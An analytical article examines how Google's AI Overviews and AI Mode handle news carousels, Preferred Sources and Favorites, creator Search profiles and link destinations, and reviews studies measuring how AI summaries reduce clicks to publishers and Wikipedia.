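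The carousels reached AI Mode on 25 August, according to *Google Brings Developing-Topic Link Carousels To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). In October, Google announced that it was extending them to more countries and languages. This could be a large change outside the English-speaking world. In July, NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, looked at more than 40 countries and found Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews only in the United States and the United Kingdom.

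India is probably one of the new countries, because Schwartz illustrated the October expansion with a screenshot labelled "India".

### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

Top Stories, Google's long-standing box of news articles on the results page, is an important source of visits for news sites. AI Overviews had begun to push it down the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) reported in March that the summaries were appearing for breaking news. Top Stories had usually come first for such news, with an AI Overview appearing only later, if at all.

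The new carousels move Top Stories into the AI Overview. *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, by NewzDash's founder, Shehata (2026), reported that this happened in 15.5% of US and 17.46% of UK results for trending news that showed Top Stories. According to Tobitt, the analysis covered more than 17 million Top Stories over the 30 days to 28 July.

The summary line of Search Engine Journal's *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands* (2026) gives the US figure as 15.5% of all US trending news queries, but according to the article itself, it is a share of only those queries that showed Top Stories. If 600 of 1,000 trending searches showed Top Stories, for example, 15.5% of those 600 would be 93 searches, or 9.3% of the total. NewzDash also tracked only trending topics, so the figure does not describe news searches in general.

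The share varied greatly by subject. The table shows NewzDash's July figures alongside its earlier count of how often news searches produced an AI Overview at all. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reported that count in March.

| News category | Searches with an AI Overview, March | Top Stories results with the carousel inside the AI Overview, US, July | Same, UK, July |
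|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 24.19% | 35.05% | 31.52% |
| World | 16.86% | 31.79% | 18.90% |
| National | 14.40% | 20.82% | 16.07% |
| Technology | 38.23% | 18.25% | 11.09% |
| Business | 36.58% | 17.54% | 17.30% |
| Sports | 21.51% | 16.45% | 21.05% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5.38% | 11.19% | 15.91% |
| Health | 60.51% | 1.52% | 0.00% |

Health had by far the most AI Overviews in March but almost no carousels inside them in July. Shehata suggests that Google may treat categories differently because of the sensitivity of the subject, the sources available, or for other reasons, but his data cannot show which reasons apply.

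At least 35% of the US entertainment results that showed Top Stories in July also had an AI Overview, since that share had the carousel inside one. In March, 24% of entertainment searches had an AI Overview. The July figure covers only results with Top Stories, which may explain some of the gap, but Google probably also extended AI Overviews to more news searches between March and July. Tobitt also took the carousels as a sign that Google was using AI Overviews more for breaking news.

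In the results NewzDash tracked, Top Stories appeared either inside the AI Overview or in its own box, never in both. The embedded carousel helps outlets whose headlines would otherwise have been below a long AI answer, but outlets that would have been at the top of a page without an AI answer now have to compete with Google's text. Shehata expects the embedded position to attract more clicks than a box further down, but he had no click-through rates to confirm it.

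He also expects publishers who use Google's opt-out switch for AI answers will lose their place in these carousels. Google has not confirmed this or said whether it would show the ordinary Top Stories box instead.

### Choosing Preferred Sources

Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India on 12 August 2025. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) presented the feature as a way to see more of a favourite sports blog or local news outlet. The feature originally affected only the ordinary results page. Readers clicked an icon next to the "Top stories" heading, searched for an outlet by name and selected it. The outlet then appeared more often for relevant news searches, both in Top Stories and in a section called "From your sources", according to Google's instructions in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preferred Sources Now Global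 & Adds Spotlighting Subscriptions*.

The feature became available in all supported languages in April 2026 and reached AI Overviews and AI Mode in May (Keverenge, 2026, *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*). Any website that publishes fresh content is eligible. Google promised to label users' chosen sites in AI answers so that they are easy to spot. For Top Stories, it had already promised that chosen sites would be both labeled and more likely to appear.

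On 20 August 2026, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) announced a button that publishers can place on their pages. Publishers could already link to Google's settings, but readers who followed the link left the article and had to find their way back. The new button adds the site and returns the reader to the same point on the page, according to *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* (Rijo, 2026). The simplest version takes two lines of code.

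A reader can choose only a whole domain or subdomain. If a newspaper publishes its recipes at food.example.com, a reader can select them separately, but not if they are at example.com/food. In the second case, someone who wants the recipes without the politics has to choose both or neither. Rijo notes that many publishers moved their sections into folders on one site on the advice of SEO specialists, so readers can't select those sections separately.

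### People and sites

Google has published two measures of the growth of Preferred Sources. The number of users rose more than sevenfold between January and October. The number of different sites people have selected rose by about 74%, from more than 345,000 in late May to more than 600,000 on 20 August.

The count of sites does not show how popular any of them is. It stays the same if 1,000 new users all choose a national newspaper that others have already chosen, but rises by 20 if one existing user adds 20 blogs that nobody had chosen before. Rijo's headline calls the increase of 255,000 "selections", but these are newly selected sites. The number of selections must be higher, since many people will have chosen the same well-known outlets.

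Google did not give the number of users behind the sevenfold increase. Growth from 100,000 people to 700,000 would matter little to most publishers, unlike growth from 10 million to 70 million. The feature also expanded during the year to more languages, more parts of Search and publishers' own pages. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who could not use it, or had never heard of it, in January.

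Keverenge was still reporting growth of "more than sevenfold" on 1 December. Either Google had reused its October figure or the growth had slowed considerably.

Google also reported that people are "twice as likely" to click through to a Preferred Source. It published this figure in May, in the same post that announced the feature for AI answers, so the figure probably comes mainly from Top Stories. It is also weak evidence that the feature causes clicks, because people choose outlets they already like and might have clicked on them twice as often without any label.

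### The merger into Favorites

On 1 December 2026, Loew announced that Google was combining Preferred Sources with the follow feature in Discover, a feed that recommends articles and videos without the user typing a search. Google's *Catch up with the creators and publishers you care about on Discover* had introduced the follow feature soon after Preferred Sources launched. The feature covered articles, YouTube videos and social media posts.

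The combined feature is called Favorites. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying each choice now applies in Top Stories, the AI features and Discover. Existing choices carry over automatically. Google's screenshots of AI Mode show a blue tick and the word "Favorite" next to links from a chosen site.

The rollout was due to continue through the week of 1 December, according to *Forget Bookmarks, Google Is Making It Easier To Follow Your Favorite Sites* (deCourville, 2026). Signed-in readers can add a site from Google's Favorites page, a plus sign beside Top Stories, or a button on the publisher's site. AI Overviews and AI Mode have a "Manage your Favorites" option.

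Under the new arrangement, a site that someone follows in Discover becomes a Favorite in both Discover and Search unless they remove it. This saves people from setting up the same list twice, but they may have made the two lists for different reasons. Someone might follow a celebrity gossip site in Discover to pass the time, but not want it to get priority when they search for news about a court case.

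Android Authority's *Forget Search, these 2 Google services desperately need Preferred Sources instead* (2025) raised a related objection more than a year earlier. Its writer used Search to find a variety of sources and saw little point in highlighting favourites there, but wanted the feature in Discover and Google News. Favorites brings users' chosen sources to Discover and also expands their use in Search.

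The merger will also make growth harder to track. If Google reports how many people have Favorites, the total will presumably include everyone who had followed something in Discover, so publishers could not compare it with the earlier figures for Preferred Sources unless Google separated the two groups.

### Related-article links

On 6 May 2026, Budaraju introduced the related-article links at the end of some answers. In Budaraju's example, someone who asks how cities have added green space might see links to a case study of a restored stream in Seoul or a report on how architects designed the High Line, a park on a former railway line in New York.

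Google's illustration in May put these links under the heading "Further Exploration" rather than "Dive Deeper". The thumbnails and the "more clickable design" came in October. A picture of the stream in Seoul could show what the case study is about, and it makes the link easier to notice after several paragraphs of text. A thumbnail will help less if the page has only a stock photograph.

These links may not lead people to click more, because only those who reach the end of the answer see them. Some of those readers will have found what they needed and will leave, while others will be interested enough to continue. The second group is probably smaller, but its visits may be worth more to a website, since someone who opens a long case study after reading a summary presumably wants the detail.

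### Many outlets or familiar ones

Google presents the carousels as a way to spread attention. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Robby Stein said in August the aim was to connect people with "original coverage and a range of perspectives". A row of cards gives several outlets a chance to reach the same searcher. People have selected 600,000 sites, which shows that their preferences extend well beyond the large newspapers, even if many of those sites have only a handful of supporters.

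Google's May post also described adding "Highly Cited" labels to more article links on the results page, to point readers to reporting that many other stories refer to. Google's example was an article about a school board meeting. A local paper that breaks such a story could get visits that would otherwise go to larger outlets repeating it. However, these labels are separate from the carousels, and Google did not promise them inside AI answers.

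The little evidence available suggests that well-known outlets get the best places. Tobitt tried two searches on 30 July, one about social care and one about the sentencing of a funeral director. The BBC and *The Guardian* had the most visible links in both, although *Caring Times*, a smaller specialist publication, also appeared prominently in the social care carousel. Two searches are far too few to show a pattern, and the same two organisations might also have led an ordinary Top Stories box.

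Greg Jarboe, a search marketing specialist, argued in Search Engine Journal that the carousels help with trust, which he considers the main problem of AI Overviews. Readers can see which newsrooms are covering the story. If he is right, outlets that readers already recognise should benefit most, because an unfamiliar name is less likely to reassure them.

Preferred Sources and Favorites add to this advantage. People have to come across a site before they can choose it, and the August button reaches only readers who are already on the site. If 1% of visitors press it, a site with a million monthly visitors gains 10,000 supporters and a site with 20,000 gains 200. If the smaller site's readers are more devoted and 10% press it, the site would gain 2,000, which narrows the gap. Loyalty therefore helps some small outlets, though mostly with people who already know them.

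The carousels probably spread visits among more outlets when the searcher has no favourites, at least compared with an AI answer that has no news links. People who have chosen favourites are likely to make more of those visits to the sites on their list. How much this matters depends on how many people have chosen favourites, and Google has published only how fast that number is growing. To settle whether the carousels spread visits, Google would need to release the share of carousel clicks that go to the most visited outlets, separately for searchers with and without favourites.

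## Creator names and other links that lead to Google pages

In the week of 15 October, Google began testing links on the names of creators and publishers in AI Mode's video results. Clicking a name opens that creator's Search profile, which is a page on Google, whereas a card in a news carousel opens an article on the publisher's own site.

### What a Search profile contains

Google launched Search profiles in June 2026. In *Google Search is making it even easier to follow your favorite publishers*, McNeal (2026) compared them to pages on a social network. Each one gathers a creator's or publication's latest articles, videos and social posts. On a phone, people could already reach a profile from a knowledge panel, a name in the Discover feed or the profile's own web address.

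Google's illustrated guide shows a food creator's profile. The profile has a "Links" section for a website, a shop or a subscription sign-up page, and a feed of recent posts that visitors can filter by platform.

Google automatically adds new posts from a creator's linked social accounts, such as YouTube videos, to their profile feed, usually within a day or two. According to Google's help page on managing profiles, "web links" do not add content to the feed, so a creator who adds a blog this way gets only a link to it. Google promises articles on profiles, so some publishers' articles must get there by another route.

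A profile also affects what people see when they search for the creator's name. According to Google's page for creators, the knowledge panel can take its photo, links and pinned posts from the profile, and it includes an AI-written summary based on the creator's bio.

### Who can have a profile

Creators and publishers qualify for a Search profile based on their number of followers on a social or video platform. At launch, profiles were available only in the United States. The minimum was 100,000 followers on YouTube or Instagram, or 300,000 on TikTok, according to *Google Launches Search Profiles For Creators With 100K Followers* (Southern, 2026).

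Google lowered the follower minimum for Search Profiles in August, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Google lowers search profile requirements*. A month later, Google lowered it again to 10,000 for American creators and websites, according to *Google Search Profiles Now Available At 10,000 Followers* (Southern, 2026). They now need only one account of that size on YouTube, Instagram, X or TikTok.

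Google opened profiles to India and Canada on 6 October and said Brazil would follow, according to *Google Search Profiles Expand To India & Canada & Brazil Coming Soon* (Schwartz, 2026). Gangwar's description of profiles as US-only was out of date when Google announced the creator-name test nine days later.

Some profiles had appeared elsewhere earlier. In August, Android Authority described reports of profiles in Brazil, Italy, Portugal, Spain and France, and noted that the French publication *Reporterre* had already customised its own. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Profiles Rolling Out Globally* that people outside the eligible countries had been using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to claim theirs. By 22 November they no longer needed VPNs. Clara Soteras had claimed a profile in Spain, and Gagan Ghotra had found the option in accounts with addresses in Australia,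 Singapore and Dubai.

Google confirmed the worldwide rollout of Search profiles on 1 December, according to *Google Search Profiles Goes Global With Analytics* (Schwartz, 2026). The rollout gives many more creators a page their names can link to, but it does not mean that searchers everywhere can now click those names in AI Mode.

The follower rule favors people who publish on social platforms over those who publish on their own sites. A hobbyist with 10,000 TikTok followers and no website can qualify, while a local newspaper with 50,000 readers but only 4,000 followers on its largest social account does not.

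### Setting one up

A creator first has to check whether a profile already exists, because Google may have generated one for anyone who meets the requirements and has a knowledge panel. If none exists, the creator signs in to a Google account, then to at least one social or video account with enough followers, and clicks "Create Profile". Google's *Create a new Search profile* sets a minimum age of 18, although an adult can manage a profile for someone younger.

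The profile's handle matches that of the creator's most-followed linked account, unless someone else has taken it. Creators can add other accounts, but Google may refuse any that are irrelevant to the profile, even if the creator can prove they own them. Creators can also link Facebook and personal websites, and by November some users could add LinkedIn, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Profiles Adding LinkedIn*.

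Owners who claim an automatic profile can pin up to eight posts and add up to eight links, according to Google's *Claim an existing Search profile*. Changes to the name, bio or social links stay "Pending" until Google approves them.

This matters for the AI Mode test because a creator's name could link to a profile the creator has never seen. If Google has not put the creator's website on that profile, visitors may have no direct link to it. They could still open one of the creator's social posts and look for the website there, but few are likely to do so.

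### From the video to the creator's site

Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight asks AI Mode for help, and the answer includes a video by a creator who explains passengers' rights. Her website has a template letter for claiming a refund. The traveller clicks her name, which opens her Search profile, and then clicks the website link there. That link opens her home page, so the traveller still has to find the letter.

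Google's illustration of a profile has a "Show all" option, which suggests that some links may be hidden at first. If her website is one of them, the traveller needs an extra click to see it. A link beside the video that led directly to the template letter would have taken one click.

Each extra step gives people another chance to leave. If 20 searchers click the creator's name and a quarter of them continue to her website, she gets five visits. A direct link with the same 20 clicks would bring her 20 visits, and she would need 80 clicks on her name to match that.

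However, people who click a name may want to know who the person is. Before following the creator's advice about a refund, the traveller might reasonably want to see whether she often covers the subject or usually reviews hotels. A profile can show that more quickly than a template letter. Google makes a similar case on its help page, which describes profiles as a way for people to discover creators and their work more easily.

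Visitors can also follow the creator from the profile. According to Google's help page, creating a profile does not directly affect how her work ranks in Search, but followers may see more of it in Discover. Loew announced in December that Google had merged Discover follows into Favorites, so a follow will presumably help her in Search as well. A follow could be worth more to her than a visit if it leads the traveller to watch her videos for years.

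Schwartz was less enthusiastic. In his summary of the October changes, he pointed out that the name links go to Google pages "first". That word is accurate because the profile can still lead to the creator's own site, but only after the reader has viewed another Google page.

Which view is more convincing depends partly on the alternative to a profile link. If the alternative is an unlinked name, the profile link gives the creator a new way to be found, and she loses a visit only if the searcher would otherwise have reached her work another way, such as by opening the video. If the alternative is a direct link, the profile link probably reduces visits to her website. Google could offer both by linking the name to the profile and putting a separate link to the website beside it.

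The effect of these links also depends on how the creator earns money. Someone who makes a living from YouTube ads may welcome a profile full of their videos, but a newspaper that sells subscriptions needs people to reach its website.

Google plans to add "insights" about creators' "top-performing posts and overall reach" to their profiles. Google told Schwartz that these would arrive in the coming weeks, although his December headline suggests that they already had. Reach would show a creator how many people saw her work on Google. To judge the name links, she would also need to know how many people came to her profile from AI Mode and how many continued to her site.

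### Links that open AI Mode

*Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in September, Gagan Ghotra found links at the bottom of AI Overviews that looked like ordinary web links but opened AI Mode with a follow-up question. Ghotra called this a test and another "tactic" to move people from the usual search results into AI Mode.

The traveller might see a link about refunds for tickets bought through an agent and expect an article. Instead, Google would write a second answer. That could be useful, since the first answer may not have covered agents. The new answer's links might also lead the traveller to a better source.

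But the second answer may not include the websites from the first, because Google runs new searches to write it. The traveller also leaves the ordinary results page, which listed other sites below the AI Overview.

How these links look is a bigger problem than where they lead. People are used to clicking a name on a social network and seeing that person's profile, so the creator-name links do roughly what a searcher would expect. But a searcher wouldn't expect a follow-up question after clicking what looks like a link to a web page. Google could easily fix this with a label such as "Ask in AI Mode".

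Google had already added underlined words to AI Overviews that open a new Google search. It launched them in English in the United States and argued that they made topics easier to explore. Search Engine Land advised publishers to assume that Google would send less traffic to them and more to its own results.

### Sorting the links by destination

Southern's September article classified the links in AI Overviews by where they lead. The table does the same for both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and includes the October changes. The last column gives the fewest clicks a searcher needs to reach a website outside Google Search.

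| Link | What the first click opens | Fewest clicks to a website |
|---|---|---|
| Inline link to a web page | The web page | 1 |
| Source card | The web page it describes | 1 |
| Link in the official-websites section | The official page | 1 |
| News carousel card or related-article link | The article | 1 |
| Small link icon that opens source cards | A panel of source cards | 2 |
| Underlined words that start a search | A new Google results page | 2 |
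| Follow-up question in an AI Overview | An answer in AI Mode | 2 |
| Creator's name on a video in AI Mode | The creator's Search profile | 2 |

Some of these designs date from 2025, and Google may have changed or withdrawn them since. Designs that take two clicks also differ greatly. A panel of source cards contains sites that Google has already chosen, so the searcher only has to pick one. On a new results page, every site has to compete again, possibly below another AI Overview.

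A link out of Google Search can still lead to a site Google owns, such as YouTube. A searcher who goes from a creator's name to her profile and then to one of her YouTube videos has visited three Google pages, including the original answer. The creator may earn money from the video, but her own website gets no visit.

### Why more links may not mean more routes

Several links can lead to the same place. In August 2024, the SEO specialist Lily Ray posted a screenshot of an AI Overview with about 20 link icons. She said the icons came in batches, with every icon in a batch leading to the same destination. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With Tons Of Link Icons* reproduced the example. If each batch had four icons, the 20 icons would have led to only five destinations.

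AI Overviews often linked to Google's own pages even before creators' names became clickable. SE Ranking, a company that makes SEO software, studied 141,507 AI Overviews and found that 43.42% contained links to Google's search results, according to Search Engine Journal. The study predates the 2026 designs, so the share may be quite different now.

The number of sources also depends on the length of the answer. In the same study, answers of under 600 characters cited about five sources, while those of over 6,600 characters cited around 28. That is at most about 120 characters per source in the shorter answers and at least about 236 in the longer ones. Google can therefore cite more sources by writing longer answers, though with more text between them.

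Suppose the answer about the cancelled flight has ten links. Four icons open the same panel of three websites, two underlined phrases start new searches, two follow-up questions open AI Mode, one creator's name opens a profile and one link goes to the airline's refund form. Only the refund link takes the traveller to another website in one click, and that would still be true if Google added two more follow-up questions and so increased the number of links by 20%.

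A more useful count would cover the different websites a searcher can reach in one click, and would count those behind a panel or another Google page separately. Google makes part of this distinction in Search Console, which counts a click on a link in an AI Overview if it opens an external page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025). The same article found that repeating a search a minute later could bring up different source cards, so anyone doing the count would need to run each search several times.

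Peec AI's September figure for external links separates links to other websites from links to Google. But Google did not break down the increase in inline links it announced in October by destination, so publishers cannot tell how many of the additional links could bring them a visit.

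## What the studies show about clicks and lost traffic

Google has released few figures on how often people click source links, so the evidence comes mostly from publishers' traffic records and from researchers who tracked people's searches. Nearly all of it suggests that websites get fewer visits when Google shows an AI Overview. Estimates of the drop range from about 5% to 89%, largely because they measure different things.

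All of these measurements predate 15 October 2026. They help show how many visits Google's new links would need to restore, but not how many the links have brought.

### Publishers' falling Google traffic

Chartbeat's software counts page views on its clients' websites and records where readers came from. Its data show that hundreds of publishers together lost 40% of their referrals from Google Search between July 2025 and July 2026, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. The decline was twice as steep as the previous year's, which implies that referrals fell by about 20% that year. A publisher that matched both figures would have gone from 100 Google referrals in July 2024 to 80 in July 2025 and 48 in July 2026.

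In Chartbeat's earlier counts, traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and traffic from Discover fell 21%, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) used Chartbeat counts to report falls of 34% for Search and 15% for Discover in the year to December 2025. The periods overlap, so the two sets of figures mostly measure the same losses.

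Some publishers have lost far more traffic than others. PPC Land reported that Chartbeat attributes large publishers' smaller losses to their better-known names and their investment in products that readers come to directly. Small sites often depend on readers who first find them through search.

The newest Chartbeat figures cover the third quarter of 2026, which ended two weeks before Google's announcement. Search engines' share of page views had fallen to 12% for North American publishers (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). Southern cautioned that a lower share alone does not show that search sent fewer readers. If a site gets 200 of its 1,000 page views from search and then gains 600 from its newsletter, the share from search drops from 20% to 12.5% even though search sends as many readers as before. The 40% figure is stronger evidence because it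 measures the referrals themselves.

Total traffic to news sites has fallen too. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that US web traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But November 2024 had a presidential election, so the starting point was unusually high.

### Other causes of the fall

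Referral totals cannot show how much of the loss AI answers caused. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google also released a core update in August 2024, three months after it launched AI Overviews. Direct visits to publishers were also falling at the time. AI Overviews are unlikely to stop people from typing a newspaper's address into a browser, so some people may have been reading less news online.

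That explanation fits the latest figures less well. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits grew while the declines in Search and Discover traffic steepened. "Dark social" traffic, which comes from links people share privately, such as in messages, also grew. Readers were still interested in these publishers, but fewer were arriving from Google.

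AI Overviews probably don't explain all of the lost traffic, because traffic from Discover fell too. People scroll through Discover without searching, so summaries on the search results page can't have caused that drop. Either Google must have changed what it recommends there, or people must have used the feed differently.

Some people also now ask a chatbot instead of searching Google. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes how chatbot adoption leads to fewer web searches. Publishers get little of this traffic back. Axios reported that page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled during 2025, but that chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views.

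Some well-known traffic losses began before Google had AI answers. UCLA Anderson Review mentions that *Business Insider* lost 55% of its organic search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last 11 of those 36 months.

### The *Daily Mail*'s 89%

DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail* and *Metro*, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that AI Overviews had cut click-through rates by as much as 89%, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. DMG Media based the figure on desktop searches in the UK. It reported a click-through rate (presumably the share of impressions that led to a click) of 25.23% when the *Daily Mail* ranked in the top ten and there was no AI Overview, and 2.79% when there was an AI Overview and a visible *Daily Mail* link.

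The comparison covers one publisher in one country on one type of device, and the company was trying to persuade a regulator to act. It also compares two different groups of searches. Questions with one-line answers are more likely to trigger an AI Overview, and may never have brought the *Daily Mail* many clicks.

The 89% fall also applies only to searches with an AI Overview, not to all of the *Daily Mail*'s traffic. The paper would lose about 9% of its search visits if AI Overviews affected a tenth of the searches that used to bring it clicks, and about 45% if they affected half.

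Carly Steven, the newspaper's director of SEO, made this point herself at a Digiday conference in October 2025. She put the average drop at 80–90%, up from the 56% she had cited that May, but said it had not been catastrophic, according to Briefly's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. AI Overviews did not appear for many of the keywords the newspaper cares about. DMG Media's submission may help explain this. It describes AI Overviews replacing Top Stories once a story stopped trending, typically after six to nine hours. The *Daily Mail* could therefore still get the first rush of readers but lose those who searched the next day.

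Other publishers' figures are lower. Authoritas, which makes SEO software, found that UK publishers' click-through rate per query fell by almost 50% on both mobile and desktop when an AI Overview appeared. Brooker (2025) reports in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* that this research was also part of a complaint to the regulator. Digital Content Next, a trade body, collected traffic figures from 19 members for May and June 2025. Abu-Fadel reports that these members lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic.

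### What Pew's volunteers clicked

The Pew Research Center had no stake in that dispute, and its browsing data from March 2025 covers every kind of website. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (August 2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed 68,879 different searches by Pew's 900 American volunteers. The volunteers clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview, but on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on about 1% of visits.

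They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an AI Overview (26%) than on a page without one (16%). They may have found what they needed or given up, and a list of web addresses can't show which.

The tracking software recorded the addresses people visited but not the contents of the results pages, so the researchers loaded all the searches again on 10 and 11 April to find out which ones produced an AI Overview. Some searches will have produced one in April but not in March, or the reverse, and so been put in the wrong group. If these errors were random, they made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

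The 1% figure may also be slightly low. The researchers collected at most three sources from each AI Overview, the number Google showed on desktop before the searcher asked for more, so a click on a fourth source would not have counted as a click on the AI Overview.

A more serious problem is that the two groups of searches already differed. AI Overviews appeared more often for longer searches, questions, and searches with both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long does a passport last" probably needs to visit fewer websites than someone who types "passport photos", with or without an AI Overview.

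Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that controlled for these features and for each person's general tendency to click, and the gap remained. For the simplest searches, the odds of a click were about half as high with an AI Overview, but the gap narrowed as searches got longer. The researchers did not conclude that AI Overviews caused the difference, because they could control only for features they could observe. Google does not publish the rules that decide when an AI Overview appears, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes, so a model can't fully account for them.

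Google dismissed Pew's original 2025 findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Differences between the searches with and without AI Overviews are a fair reason to doubt that the overviews caused the whole gap in clicks, but they don't undermine the finding that people rarely clicked the cited sources.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of different searches. Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension and recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install it. For two weeks in January and February 2026, the extension left Google Search unchanged for 396 of them, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95%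 of both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

The extension could still detect when Google had tried to show an AI Overview, which happened on about 42% of searches, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without the Overview.

According to PPC Land, which covered the June revision of the paper, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the AI Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The researchers calculated a fall of 39.8%. They counted clicks from anywhere on the page except advertisements, so the 0.37 includes clicks on links inside the AI Overview. People made no such clicks in 73% of searches with the AI Overview and 54% without it.

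On searches where Google had not tried to show an AI Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically. This is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference, because anything else that differed between the groups should have affected those searches too.

The experiment's 39.8% and Chartbeat's 40% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Chartbeat measured one year's change in all Google Search referrals to publishers, while Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of AI Overviews on visits to any website, and only for searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches in their April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 without them, a fall of about 19%. AI Overviews in their early 2026 form would explain roughly half of a publisher's 40% fall if news sites lost clicks at the same rate as other sites and AI Overviews had not affected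 that publisher a year earlier.

Almost all the lost clicks came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When it was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google decides where to put each AI Overview, so the two groups of searches may differ, and the comparison doesn't prove that moving the overview down would restore the clicks. The first-ranked result lost the most, falling from 23 clicks per 100 searches to 12.

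PPC Land reports a large effect on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, but no clear effect on navigational searches or searches to buy or do something. The samples for the last two types were smaller, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

After two weeks, both groups of volunteers gave their searches almost the same scores for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal acknowledged on a podcast that people may forget small conveniences before they fill in a survey (transcript in Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*). Still, the result is awkward for Google, which justifies AI Overviews partly by how much people like them.

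The sample included only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, browsed a good deal and had joined a website that pays research participants. The study did not track phones. Two weeks is also a short time, although Sen said the results held when the researchers swapped the two groups afterwards.

In the experiment's third group, of 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode. They made only 0.36 clicks per search, with a whole conversation counted as one search. Many of these volunteers removed the extension or found a way round it, so those who stayed were not a random group. Agarwal and Sen treat the figure as exploratory. It is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, but there is little other evidence of how many visits AI Mode sends to websites.

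### Wikipedia and the US launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied real traffic on a much larger scale in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to EU countries by default until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. They could therefore compare the same articles in different languages before and after the US launch.

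Researchers matched 499,927 Wikipedia articles in English and German, and 530,873 in English and French, and counted monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. After AI Overviews launched, search traffic to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month as a result.

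Average monthly search visits per English Wikipedia article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, a drop of 15.7%. Visits to the matching German articles also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, even though few German readers could have seen an AI Overview. This suggests that AI Overviews did not cause all of the English drop. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German articles kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, which leaves a loss of about 5.5% that the German decline doesn't account for.

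This method works only if the two editions would have followed the same trend without AI Overviews. The researchers found no significant gap when they tested a false launch date of March 2024, two months early. They also calculated that the result would stop being statistically clear if other causes had pushed the trends apart by about 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French, which isn't a very wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a much bigger loss, 16.53%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

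The loss averages in many searches that AI Overviews could not have affected, so it looks small beside the experiment's 39.8%. Only 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, and Google showed AI Overviews on only some American searches. If all of the loss came from American traffic, search visits from the United States fell by about 13%. That is not far from the experiment's 19% across all searches, and some of the difference may be because Google showed AI Overviews less widely in 2024.

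Links in AI Overviews did not make up for the visits Wikipedia lost, even though it is among the sources AI Overviews cite most often and so should be one of the sites best placed to benefit.

### Google's side

Elizabeth Reid gave Google's fullest reply in an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, which Digiday described as part of an effort to calm publishers. She wrote that total organic clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also reported slightly more "quality clicks", which Google defines as clicks after which people don't quickly return to the results.

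Reid's explanation was that AI Overviews lead people to search more and ask longer questions, and that the results page now has more links. She acknowledged that some searches end with the answer, such as a search for the date of the next full moon. But she argued that people who want to explore a subject or buy something still click, and that their visits are worth more because the AI answer has already given them the background.

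She accepted that some sites were losing traffic. She said people were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, and that sites offering these were generally gaining. She thought reports of dramatic overall losses were wrong because they used flawed methods, relied on isolated examples or counted losses that predated the AI features.

Those criticisms apply to some of the evidence. The *Daily Mail*'s 89% is an isolated example, and much of *Business Insider*'s loss came before AI Overviews. But none of the criticisms applies to Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which they ran several months after Reid's post.

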